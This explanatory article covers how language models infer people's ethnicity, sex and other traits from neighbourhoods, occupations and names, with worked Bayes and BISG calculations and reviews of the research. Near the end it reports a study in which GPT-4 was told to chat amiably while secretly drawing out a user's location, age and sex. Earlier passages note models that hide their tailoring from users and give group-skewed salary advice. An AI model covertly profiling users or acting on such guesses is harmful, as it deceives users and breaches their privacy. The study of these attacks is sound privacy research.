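# How AI models guess ethnicity and other traits from places and jobs

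## What a neighbourhood or a job can give away

People who write to a chatbot or post on a forum mention where they live, where they work and what they do for a living. These details correlate with traits they haven't mentioned. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns many of these correlations from its training text, so it can estimate a person's ethnicity, sex or income from a street or a profession. Researchers have studied how accurate these estimates are, when models make them unprompted, and whether they affect the models' advice or decisions.

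The best-known example is a hypothetical one that Mislav Balunović, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, gave in an interview with the magazine WIRED in October 2023. He said that a user who mentions living near a certain restaurant in New York City may give a model enough to work out the district, recall who lives there and infer that the user is very probably Black. Balunović was explaining *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues, a study in which language models guessed personal details of Reddit users from their comments. The paper did not test the restaurant example, and race is not among the eight traits that the researchers tried to recover from Reddit. But other outlets soon reported the example as a test result. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT can infer personal details from anonymous text* (2023) described a model that had received such a text and made the inference, and BGR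 ran much the same account.

An appendix to the paper reports a similar test. Staab and colleagues took the census records of 1,000 foreign-born people in New York and gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, each person's census area, income, citizenship status and class of work. They asked it for three guesses at the person's race, with the most likely first. GPT-4 did noticeably better than a rule that always names the most common group, although it had seen no examples from the data. On place of birth, income and sex, it nearly matched a conventional classifier that the researchers had trained on about 100,000 records, but they do not claim this for race. Because GPT-4 received all four facts together, the result does not show how much the census area contributed by itself.

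The restaurant example has four steps. The restaurant is the cue, a detail in a text that correlates with a trait the text does not state. The model connects the cue to a place, the district where the restaurant stands. The district has a base rate, the share of its residents who have a given trait. Roughly one American in eight is Black, for example, but in some New York districts a large majority of residents are. Finally, the model applies the district's base rate to guess one person's trait. A job takes one step fewer, because the word "nurse" leads straight to the share of nurses who are women. In both cases the last step is the doubtful one, because a base rate describes a population and the individual may be an exception. How far the base rate should shift an estimate about a single resident can be calculated.

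An employer who reads a postcode on a job application can make the same inference without a computer, and institutions once made it on a large scale. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an American federal agency, graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Its surveyors counted the presence of Black residents against a district. Redlining means refusing loans in such districts, whatever the applicant's finances. The law now restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as race, ethnicity, sex and religion, but an address usually isn't one of them. Permitted information such as an address can serve as a proxy for a protected attribute when the two correlate, so a lender with a good enough proxy doesn't need to ask about race.

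### Where a model gets its statistics

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers run it over a huge amount of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Nobody has to enter population tables separately, because the writing already includes them. Wikipedia lists American states and cities by race and ethnicity, and automated programs have drafted many of its articles on places from official statistics, in a fixed format. News reports mention a district and a community in the same sentence. Biographies pair professions with pronouns, and a model will predict "he" or "she" more accurately in a midwife's biography if it has learned that midwives tend to be women.

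The program picks up these patterns unevenly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave with ten large datasets on the US population. It scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than a baseline that uses no knowledge of the data, such as random guessing, and 100 means statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. On questions that involved a single known trait, the best models averaged 22 when they simply answered and 41 when the prompt asked them for a probability. They did best on arrests by race and sex, census data on work and income, degrees by sex, and occupations by sex and race. The statistics needed to guess traits from someone's job are therefore among those that models reproduce most accurately.

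Models did badly on harder questions, which combined two to five traits of a person. A forecaster who knew only the national average for each question would have scored 46 on a selection of them, and Plečko and colleagues note that if that score were treated as zero, every model's score would fall to about zero. Models were also weak on local knowledge. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested a range of models on questions about individual US counties. The best reached 56.8% on narrative questions, and none reached 15.5% on numerical ones.

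Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable. Even so, the results suggest that "recall the population statistics" is too simple a description of what happened inside those older models. A model may have no usable percentage for a district and still strongly associate its name with a community, because thousands of articles mention the two together. That association is enough for a crude guess but much less useful for judging how confident the guess should be.

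Inferring a trait differs from repeating a memorised fact about a named person. *SynthPAI*, by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, illustrates memorisation with a Mr Bud, whose address appears in the training text. Given the start of the sentence about him, a model may complete it with the address. Memorisation can expose only people whose details were in the training text, whereas inference, as Staab and colleagues point out, can happen with any text that someone gives the model, including a new comment by a person with no other information online.

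A model that appears to infer a trait may instead have memorised it. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests this for names, another kind of cue, by checking models' guesses of ethnicity against American voter files. North Carolina's file is free to download, so its entries could well have been in the training data. Yet the guesses stayed accurate for people who first registered after the developers had collected that data, and for invented names that appear in no voter file. A model that relied on memorised entries should have done worse on both.

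### Recovering a trait, forming a guess, acting on it

The phrase "AI can tell your race" often covers three different claims: that a trait can be recovered from a text, that a model guesses the trait without being asked, and that the guess changes what the model does. Researchers test these claims separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A model can guess a trait on request if the text contains enough information. In the opening example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains online about the long wait for a hook turn at a junction, and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common. A model that has identified the city can then use its base rates to guess other traits. Many real conversations reveal less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 conversations that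 people from 75 countries had held with chatbots, and asked it to guess seven traits of each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always guessing the most common group scored 73.2. Participants had often been instructed to discuss their values or something controversial, and such conversations may not mention a restaurant or an employer. The result shows that not every chat contains enough information to guess these traits, but it provides little evidence about chats that contain a strong cue.

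Models guess people's traits in the course of other tasks. If a user asks for a short story about a scientist with a university degree and doesn't specify the character's sex, the story will probably need a "he" or a "she", and the model supplies one. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) analyzes 9,600 such stories from OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Each prompt gave one of fifteen occupations and said whether the person had a degree. Women made up a larger share of the characters than of the US workforce in the same occupations, except in the most heavily male ones.

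The skew grew during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. By the end, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model, while the differences between occupations persisted. Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the examples used in the first of these stages, but found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the shift. In most of the fifteen occupations, those examples referred mainly to men. The base rate a model uses can therefore differ from both the rate in the population and the rate in its training text.

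When a model writes a story, its guess appears in the text, but in many other tasks it doesn't. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gives models a single sentence about someone walking past a cosmetics store and measures the probabilities of the next word, which may lean towards one gender even when the written answer doesn't. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for all the inferences a model makes about the person it is talking to. One of its test users mentions only going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the experiment reveals the model's guess by making it fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style infobox. Asking a model whether it tailored an answer to a guess about the user is unreliable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites work in which models did this but their replies did not disclose it.

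A model can also act on its guess, for example when a user describes a job offer and asks what starting salary to request. Earlier research had found that models recommended lower salaries to non-white users, even when the preceding conversation didn't explicitly mention race. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the difference by adding salary questions to real conversation histories and comparing three models' answers across groups of users. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap between two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could vary by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

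The topic of the earlier conversation accounted for most of what they could explain. In one of their examples, whether the user had been talking about travel or about looking for work predicted the recommended salary better than the user's age or gender did. If one group raises a certain topic more often than another, the topic acts as a proxy for the group, and the group's members will on average get different advice even if the model has not guessed who they are. A gap between groups in an experiment on outcomes therefore does not establish that the model inferred the group.

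Conversely, a model's internal estimate can shift while its behaviour stays the same. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a demographic detail, such as race, gender or social class, to users' questions and measured both the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise and the reading level of its answer. The detail could shift the estimate even where the answers showed no disparity. The users stated the trait outright, so the experiment did not test whether a model would have guessed it. But it suggests that someone who checks only the answers will underestimate the associations behind them.

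In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions but left intact its ability to recognise demographic groups from names, which suggests that recognising a group and stereotyping it are not a single process. For education levels, the same way of choosing features increased the bias, and a different selection method worked better.

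## How much a place or a job reveals: the probability theory

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the amount by which a cue should change an estimate. It starts from a prior, the probability of a trait before anyone considers the cue, and produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a statement is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In odds, the rule is one multiplication:

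> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a cue. It is the proportion of people with the trait who show the cue, divided by the proportion of people without the trait who show it. A cue that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability that a person has the trait.

### A worked example

Suppose an ethnic group makes up 14% of a country, 60% of one district and 30% of one profession. A user mentions living in the district and working in the profession. Without these two cues, the odds that the user belongs to the group are 14 to 86, or about 0.163.

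Among residents of the district, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing this by the prior odds of 0.163 gives a likelihood ratio of about 9.2, which means that members of the group are about 9.2 times as likely as other people in the country to live there. In the profession, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.6. If the two cues are independent within the group and also among everyone else, their ratios multiply. The posterior odds are then 0.163 × 9.2 × 2.6, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 80%.

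Counting people gives the same answer. If the country has a million inhabitants, and the district and the profession have 10,000 members each, then the profession employs 3,000 of the group's 140,000 members (2.1%) and 7,000 of the 860,000 other people (0.8%). At those rates, about 129 of the district's 6,000 group members and 33 of its 4,000 other residents do that job. The group makes up 80% of these 162 people.

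The profession raised the estimate, even though most people in it don't belong to the group, because the group makes up 30% of the profession and only 14% of the country. Any share above 14% would have raised it. People relying on intuition tend to average the figures for the place and the profession, which wrongly gives 45%.

One such guess in five is wrong, and a more capable model can't reduce that error if the text contains no other useful information. A model that guesses right more than 80% of the time for people like these is using another cue.

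### The restaurant example in five districts

Balunović's example didn't name the restaurant, and the inference depends on where it is. The New York City Department of City Planning's *Decennial Census Data For New York City's 59 Community Districts* (2021) gives the population shares below. "Black" here means Black and not Hispanic, a group that made up 20.2% of the city's population in 2020.

| District | Black share, 2010 | Black share, 2020 | Largest group, 2020 |
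|---|---|---|---|
| East Flatbush (Brooklyn 17) | 88.4% | 78.4% | Black |
| Brownsville (Brooklyn 16) | 76.2% | 67.4% | Black |
| Central Harlem (Manhattan 10) | 63.0% | 51.8% | Black |
| East Harlem (Manhattan 11) | 31.2% | 28.1% | Hispanic (45.1%) |
| Upper East Side (Manhattan 8) | 3.2% | 2.7% | White (73.5%) |

Someone known only to live in East Flatbush can fairly be described as "very probably Black", though that guess would be wrong for more than one resident in five. In Brownsville it would be wrong for one in three. In Central Harlem, part of the most famous Black neighbourhood in the country, it would be right only slightly more than half the time, and in East Harlem it would be wrong more often than right.

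A cue can be informative without supporting a confident conclusion. An address in Central Harlem multiplies the odds for a New Yorker by about 4.2, which is a large shift, but it only raises the probability from 20.2% to about one half. An address on the Upper East Side is also informative, because it divides the odds by about nine.

The equivalent figures for jobs are in the annual tables that accompany the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. In 2025, Black workers made up 12.7% of all employed Americans, 39.3% of nursing assistants, 36.0% of security guards and 5.4% of software developers. A guess that a worker in any of these three jobs is Black would be wrong more often than right. Some jobs are much stronger cues. Asian workers held 7.5% of all jobs but 67.5% of manicure and pedicure jobs, and 87.3% of registered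 nurses were women.

A job can raise or lower the probability estimated from a place. The likelihood ratio for nursing assistants is about 4.5, so the probability that a Central Harlem resident is Black rises from 52% to 83% if the resident is a nursing assistant. It falls to 30% if the resident is a software developer. These figures are rough because they assume that a job is as strong a cue in Harlem as it is nationally, and because the two sources classify some people differently. The Bureau counts Hispanic people who identify as Black among Black workers, while the city's table counts them as Hispanic.

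### What breaks the calculation

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each cue adds new information. A text may mention a restaurant, then the nearest subway station, then a street, and all three may only identify the same district. Multiplying by the 9.2 from the worked example for each mention would raise the estimate from 60% after the first to 93% after the second and 99% after the third, but only 60% of the people in that district would be from the group.

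Cues can also overlap in less obvious ways. Suppose the profession in the example is nursing and the district has a large hospital. Nurses from outside the group may move there for the job, so that 100 of them live in the district instead of the predicted 33. If the number from the group stays at 129, its share is 56%, and knowing the profession has not raised the estimate at all. In other cases, the true figure is above 80%. Finding out which case applies requires a count of people who both live in the district and work in the profession, and such counts are much harder to find than the separate shares for each.

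#### The wrong population

A base rate applies only to the population it was measured in. Census figures for a district cover its residents, but the customers and kitchen staff of a restaurant there may live anywhere in the city, so the figures are weak evidence about them.

When a nursing assistant writes "I'm on the Upper East Side", the estimate depends heavily on whether the reader takes this as a home address. If so, the reader combines the neighborhood's 2.7% with the ratio of 4.5 and gets an 11% probability that the writer is Black. But the writer may only work there, in which case the city's 20.2% is a better starting point and the result is 53%.

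Some residents are more likely than others to end up in the sample. For example, Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, put Hispanic people at 10.7% of North Carolina's residents in 2020 but only 2.9% of the people in that year's voter file, the state's public list of registered voters. Applying the residents' rate to the file would predict more than three times as many Hispanic people as the file lists.

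The remedy is to change the prior. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, advise analysts who study a particular group of people to start from that group's own racial make-up, if they know it, rather than the nation's. For chatbot users, this would require knowing how often members of each ethnic group mention such a restaurant in their chats, which no census measures. In the district where 60% of residents belong to the group, if the other residents mentioned the restaurant three times as often as members did, the odds that a user who mentioned it was a member would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probability from 60% to 33%.

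The estimate also depends on the size of the area used. East Harlem and the Upper East Side meet at 96th Street, so a restaurant on that street is near residents of both, but the Black share of the population differs tenfold between the two districts. Figures for the surrounding blocks would be more relevant than either district's average, but small counts are less reliable because the Census Bureau adds random noise to its local population counts to protect privacy. The New York City Department of City Planning notes that errors above 10% are rare only for counts of 300 or more.

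#### Old figures and written ones

Rates also go out of date. A reader relying on the 2010 census would put the probability that a Central Harlem resident is Black at 63%. The Black share of the neighborhood fell by 11 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. By 2024 it was about 49%, according to Data USA's *NYC-Manhattan Community District 10--Harlem PUMA, NY*, a web page that republishes government statistics.

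Some of the change may come from how people are counted. In East Flatbush, the number of Black residents fell by about 10,000 over the decade, while the number of non-Hispanic residents recorded under two or more races rose by about 8,200, to more than four times its earlier level. Some of the people recorded under two or more races may be people who would have been recorded as Black ten years earlier.

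A language model has a further problem, because how often its training text mentions a group may not match the group's share of the population. Writers mention what is notable or unexpected. They specify a nurse's sex more readily when the nurse is male, since readers already assume that a nurse is female. Writers have also described Harlem as a centre of Black culture since the 1920s, and their work stays in the training text however much the population changes. A model that learns from such writing may not learn the actual share of 51.8%. If it learns 85%, its estimate for the nursing assistant in Central Harlem will be 96% instead of 83%. Later training can shift the rate again, as it did for the women in OLMo 3's stories.

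### From a probability to a label

When a person or a program reports only the most likely group, the probability that someone belongs to a different group is lost. Statisticians call this thresholding. McCartan and colleagues give the example of an analyst who takes a person with a 61% probability of being Black and records them simply as "Black". Anyone who later uses the data can't see that there was a 39% probability that the label was wrong.

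The error grows when the same rule applies to a whole population. If everyone in the five New York districts gets the label of their district's largest group, the labels are correct for 65% of the 749,146 residents. But 391,392 residents are labeled Black, while the census counted 302,885. Asian people aren't the largest group in any of the five districts, so none of the 45,776 Asian residents is labeled Asian. The rule mislabels everyone outside each district's largest group, including all 6,257 Black residents of the Upper East Side and almost half the population of Central Harlem.

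The alternative is weighting, which keeps the probabilities and adds them up. Each resident of Central Harlem then counts as 0.518 of a Black resident, 0.237 of a Hispanic resident and so on. The district totals are correct, but no individual gets a definite label.

The most likely label can also depend on how the categories are drawn. The city's table counts Hispanic residents of any race as one group, which makes them the largest in East Harlem. Data USA's *NYC-Manhattan Community District 11--East Harlem PUMA, NY* divides them by race, so the largest group is the 39,100 Black residents, and the largest Hispanic category has 24,300 people. The two sources are four years apart, but the different categories are enough to reverse the order. A model that names only one group would answer "Hispanic" using the city's categories and "Black" using Data USA's.

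#### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct. Calibration is how closely the probabilities attached to those guesses match how often they turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the cases that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% turn out to be true. Suppose two forecasters assess every resident of the district where 60% of people belong to one group. One puts each resident's chance of belonging to the group at 60%, and the other puts it at 100%. Both would guess that group for everyone and be right 60% of the time, but only the first is calibrated. A decision-maker who relied on the second would have no reason to look for further evidence.

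A useful forecaster must be calibrated and also distinguish between people, giving high probabilities to some and low ones to others. A forecaster who gave every person in the country a 14% chance of being Black would be perfectly calibrated but would reveal nothing about anyone. High accuracy can be just as uninformative. Guessing "not Black" for every Upper East Side resident would be right 97.3% of the time but would identify none of the Black residents.

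A program that writes stories about nurses can't choose pronouns that both match a real nurse as often as possible and reflect the proportions of men and women in the profession. If it always writes "she", the pronoun matches 87.3% of real registered nurses, but none of the stories includes a male nurse. If it writes "he" in about one story out of eight, the proportions are right, but the pronoun would match a randomly chosen real nurse only 78% of the time. The proportions probably matter more for a thousand stories about invented nurses, while a letter to one real nurse calls for a neutral form or asking which pronoun to use.

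### BISG: the same inference written out

Language models make these inferences without showing a calculation. In 2009, American health researchers published an explicit method for making them, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates a person's race from their surname and place of residence, and institutions use it when they have no record of race. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, but the law forbids them to discriminate by race. Because every step of BISG can be inspected, it is also a useful benchmark for language models.

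In the form that Greengard and Gelman use, the formula is:

> P(r | g, s) ∝ P(r | g) × P(r | s) ÷ P(r)

Here r is a racial group, g a place and s a surname. P(r | g) is the group's share of the people who live in the place, P(r | s) its share of the people with the surname, and P(r) its share of the whole population. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the groups must be scaled to add up to 100%. Dividing by P(r) is necessary because the shares for the place and the surname both reflect the national base rate, which would otherwise count twice.

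The calculation is the same as in the worked example, with a profession in place of the surname. The result is 0.60 × 0.30 ÷ 0.14 = 1.29 for the group and 0.40 × 0.70 ÷ 0.86 = 0.33 for everyone else. The group's share of the total is again 80%.

BISG depends on the same independence assumption. Among people of one race, a surname must give no information about where someone lives. This can fail because relatives often live near each other and the racial categories are broad. Greengard and Gelman point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. BISG puts both groups in one Asian category and assumes the same mix of surnames in both places. McCartan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to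 have a higher income. A later extension of BISG adds first names and also assumes that, within each race, a first name is independent of surname and place.

#### Who gets the wrong label

Suppose that half of the Americans with a certain surname are Black and half are White. BISG estimates the probability that a person with this name is Black at about 15% on the Upper East Side and 99% in Brownsville. If the assumption holds, both figures are correct on average. But if an analyst keeps only the most likely label, every Black person with this name on the Upper East Side is labeled White, and every White person with it in Brownsville is labeled Black.

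Many wealthy American areas are mostly White, so BISG tends to class their minority residents as White unless they have a very distinctive surname. The people it correctly labels as Black live disproportionately in segregated districts, which are often poorer. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared such labels with North Carolina voters' self-reported race and found that the errors varied with the racial make-up and the social and economic conditions of the postcode area. They warn that high overall accuracy can hide this pattern, which carries over into any disparity that an auditor measures with the labels.

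#### Testing the assumption by itself

Most tests of BISG mix errors from the independence assumption with errors from using another population's rates. Greengard and Gelman separated the two using voter files from Florida for 2020 and North Carolina for 2010 and 2020, in which voters state their own race. From each file, they calculated the shares the formula needs, by county and by surname, then applied the formula to the same voters. Because the shares were exact for those voters, any remaining error had to come from the independence assumption.

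Across Florida as a whole, BISG overestimated the number of Hispanic voters by only 1.9% and underestimated the number of Black voters by 2.1%. It was much less accurate in individual counties. It undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and in nearly half of all counties it undercounted them by at least a quarter. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. The state totals were close because overcounts in some counties nearly cancelled undercounts in others, which were concentrated where the group was small. Greengard and Gelman didn't investigate the cause. Hispanic people in such counties may more often have surnames that are common among other groups, which the formula would treat as evidence that they are not Hispanic.

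The same test shows how much a place reveals compared with a name. For each surname in each county, Greengard and Gelman measured the gap between the predicted racial shares and the actual ones, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In Florida, predictions from the county alone had an average error of 0.69, those from the surname alone 0.25, and those from BISG, which combines the two, 0.18. In the mostly White west of North Carolina in 2020, the county alone did better than the surname alone, with an error of 0.20 compared with 0.34. A place is a strong cue where nearly everyone belongs to one group. A neighbourhood would usually reveal more than a county, which is a very coarse unit.

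BISG normally uses rates from the census. With those rates, even after an adjustment for differences in voter registration, it overestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in Florida as a whole by over 25% and the number of American Indian and Alaska Native voters by over 100%. With exact rates from the voter file, both errors were below 1%.

Greengard and Gelman correct BISG with raking, an old technique for making estimates agree with known totals. They start with the BISG estimates for all registered voters in a state, then scale them until they match both the racial make-up of the state's voters, taken from a national survey, and the number of voters with each surname in each county, taken from the voter file. The surname counts add the link between surnames and places, which BISG leaves out. In Florida, raking reduced the average error in the estimated size of each county's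 racial groups from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina in 2020 from 7% to 3%.

Calibration also improved. Greengard and Gelman measured it by the largest total gap between predictions and facts over any range of predicted probabilities, so a lower score is better. For Black voters, the score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 in Florida and from 0.031 to 0.005 in North Carolina in 2020. For Hispanic voters in North Carolina, it hardly changed.

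However, the predictions for particular surnames in particular counties barely improved. On the scale from 0 to 2, their average error fell from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and rose from 0.382 to 0.383 in North Carolina. Raking made the probabilities better calibrated and the totals more accurate, but a guess about any one voter was about as uncertain as before.

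## Tests that ask a model to guess

The most direct way to measure how well a model can infer an unstated trait from a text is to ask it to guess the trait and compare its guess with the correct answer. The score depends heavily on where the researchers got the correct answers and how they phrased the question.

### Reddit comments and dating profiles

In 2023, Staab and colleagues designed a test that later studies followed. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Team members read each profile and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They could search the web for the harder cases. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. The team kept the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" of.

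Nine models then read the same comments and gave three guesses at each trait. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%, on only 40 labels). It scored 71.6% on occupation and 86.2% on location. The location score is more impressive than the score for sex, because the model had to name a place instead of choosing between two options. The human readers could also see which forum a comment came from, and they had needed to know this for 51 of the labels. GPT-4 got many of those right from the comments alone. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers.

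The 85.5% measures agreement with human readers on traits the readers had been able to infer. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the team found 28% of them. They could label location for about half of the profiles and income for about a tenth. A profile with no clue to the writer's income had no income label, so it could not lower the score. If a reader and the model both fell for the same stereotype, their shared answer counted as correct. So when a careful person could find a trait, GPT-4 usually found it too, but the study doesn't measure how often an ordinary Reddit user reveals one.

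*Language Models Model Us*, a report from a training programme for AI safety researchers, avoids this problem by using people's own answers. GPT-3.5 guessed the traits of several hundred users of the dating site OKCupid from about 300 words by each. The users had filled in their sex, ethnicity and other details in 2012. The model got ethnicity right 82% of the time, compared with 60.2% for a baseline that used only the sizes of the groups. On sexual orientation it scored 67%, far below the baseline's 93%, evidently because it gave weak evidence too much weight against a very strong base rate.

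The 82% for ethnicity calls for some caution because some writers may simply have stated their ethnicity. The researchers removed essays with words that gave away the writer's sex, but did not do the same for ethnicity. They also dropped most people who had listed more than one ethnicity, who are probably the hardest to classify. Dating profiles are also essays about oneself, so they may reveal more than other kinds of writing. In the chatbot conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, a much newer model did worse on ethnicity than it would have by always guessing the largest group.

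### Why anonymisation fails

Staab and colleagues tested how well deleting revealing details protects users from such guesses. They used a commercial tool from Microsoft to replace places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, although the tool had removed every place name it detected.

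The tool worked best when the writer had more or less stated the trait. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on medium-difficulty labels, which had required readers to reason. The paper also reports a very small drop on the hardest labels, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, so the drop may reflect a single guess.

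Such tools look for certain kinds of words, so they would probably delete the name of Balunović's restaurant but not "hook turn", which points to Melbourne without naming a place. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that later tools have the same weakness, for example when a text describes a landmark that only one city has. Deleting everything that correlates with a place would also remove much of what the writer wanted to say.

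A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out missing information. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to hold a friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they replaced real users with a second copy of GPT-4, which was told not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. This shows the attack is feasible, but a model playing a user may reveal more or less than a real person would.

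Few researchers have followed up on this work. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on privacy and language models, found that 5.8% of the published work it covered dealt with indirect inference of personal traits, and much of that concerned older technology.

### Names and counties in voter files

The Reddit study left out race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared models' guesses with the self-reported race in Florida and North Carolina voter files. Dasanaike sampled 10,000 voters from each state, split equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Six models received each voter's full name and county and had to pick one of the four categories.

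Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, fairly cheap Google model, was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters and 83.5% of those in North Carolina. BISG, which used surname and county, was right for 68.2% and 68.9%. The gap was widest for Black voters in Florida, where Gemini identified 81.7% of them and BISG identified 48.8%.

The comparison was uneven because the models were given first and middle names and BISG was not. Dasanaike corrected this in an October 2026 revision, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. A version of BISG that also uses first and middle names scored 78.0% in Florida and 78.4% in North Carolina. Nearly two thirds of Gemini's lead in Florida had therefore come from first and middle names.

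#### Why balanced samples make BISG look worse

When Black and White voters in a mostly White county share a surname, BISG labels everyone with that surname as White. These labels are usually right in the real population, but they are wrong far more often in a sample with equal numbers of each group, because the sample doesn't match the county's racial makeup.

The table below shows the size of the effect. It gives the percentage of each group in Florida that each method labeled correctly. The balanced score is the unweighted average of the four percentages. The last column averages them again, weighted by each group's share of an invented electorate that is 65% White, 15% Black, 17% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

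| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Balanced sample | Invented electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname and county | 86.8 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 68.2 | 80.3 |
| BISG, all names and county | 91.5 | 67.0 | 93.1 | 60.4 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all names and county | 88.4 | 81.7 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 87.6 |

In the invented electorate, Gemini's lead over the fuller version of BISG almost disappears. With the North Carolina figures and the same weights, BISG would score 86.2% and Gemini 83.8%, because BISG is better at recognising White voters, who are the majority.

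The balanced sample is still a reasonable choice, because a researcher who studies Black voters has good reason to prefer a method that finds 82% of them to one that finds 67%. But Gemini is more accurate than BISG only for some mixtures of people.

#### What the place added

Dasanaike also ran the test without the location, which shows how much a place contributes when the model already has a name.

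| People and details given | Model | Without place | With place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida voters, full name, county | Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Florida voters, surname only, county | Gemini 3 Flash | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 64.7% | 69.9% |
| Local officials, full name, city | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 88.3% |

Adding the county to a full name made almost no difference in Florida. (The paper's text gives GPT-4o's gain as 0.6 points, while its table implies 0.3.) The gain was five or six points when the model had only the surname. A first name often separates Black from White Americans who share a surname, so the county adds less information when the first name is known.

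A model may be using the county even if adding it raises accuracy only slightly, because accuracy changes only when the most likely label changes. The county affects the label mainly when the name leaves real doubt. If a name makes it 95% probable that a voter is Hispanic, a county that halves the odds lowers the probability to about 90%, and the label stays the same.

The result for local officials is harder to explain. Dasanaike used 1,000 officials from an existing dataset with verified race, about 65% of them White, and adding the city raised Gemini's accuracy by nine points. A city is usually smaller than a county, so its base rate should be more informative. But in a small test on 300 Florida voters, replacing the county with a ZIP code, which is smaller still, left Gemini's accuracy unchanged at 84.7%. Perhaps the difference comes from the training text, since writers describing who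 lives in a city name the city and seldom give ZIP codes.

Local officials are public figures, so a model may also be able to recall the actual person from a name and a city. For the revision, Dasanaike had an AI agent search the web for 108 officials from the same dataset, and it found a published statement of race for 105 of them. Dasanaike's checks for memorisation used voters and invented names, so they don't show whether models recall officials. The nine points may combine inference from the city with recognition of the individual, and nobody has separated the two.

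Extra information can even make a model's guesses worse. GLM-4.7-Flash, the smallest of the six models, fell from 80.5% to 60.0% on the officials when it received the city, and from 70.7% to 62.3% on Florida voters when it received the county. An ideal forecaster would never do worse on average with more information. Other details helped little. Party registration raised Gemini's score on the 300 Florida voters by two points, or six people.

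Models seem to rely on place less rigidly than BISG does. Among Black voters in North Carolina, BISG's error rate rose from about 40% in the poorest postcode areas to over 65% in the richest. In January, Dasanaike found no statistically significant link between neighborhood income and mislabeling for Gemini. In the more cautious revision, which covers more states, using a language model roughly halved this link for Black voters but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

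#### Newer models and longer reasoning

The revision also tested 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Thirty models beat the surname version of BISG in every state, but at the lowest reasoning setting only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the fuller version in all four. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in every state.

Longer reasoning sometimes made accuracy much worse. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% right with reasoning off but 33% with high reasoning, when it labeled 91% of the voters White although only a quarter were. The model may have arrived at the national base rate while reasoning and then chosen the most common group almost every time, but Dasanaike does not establish the cause.

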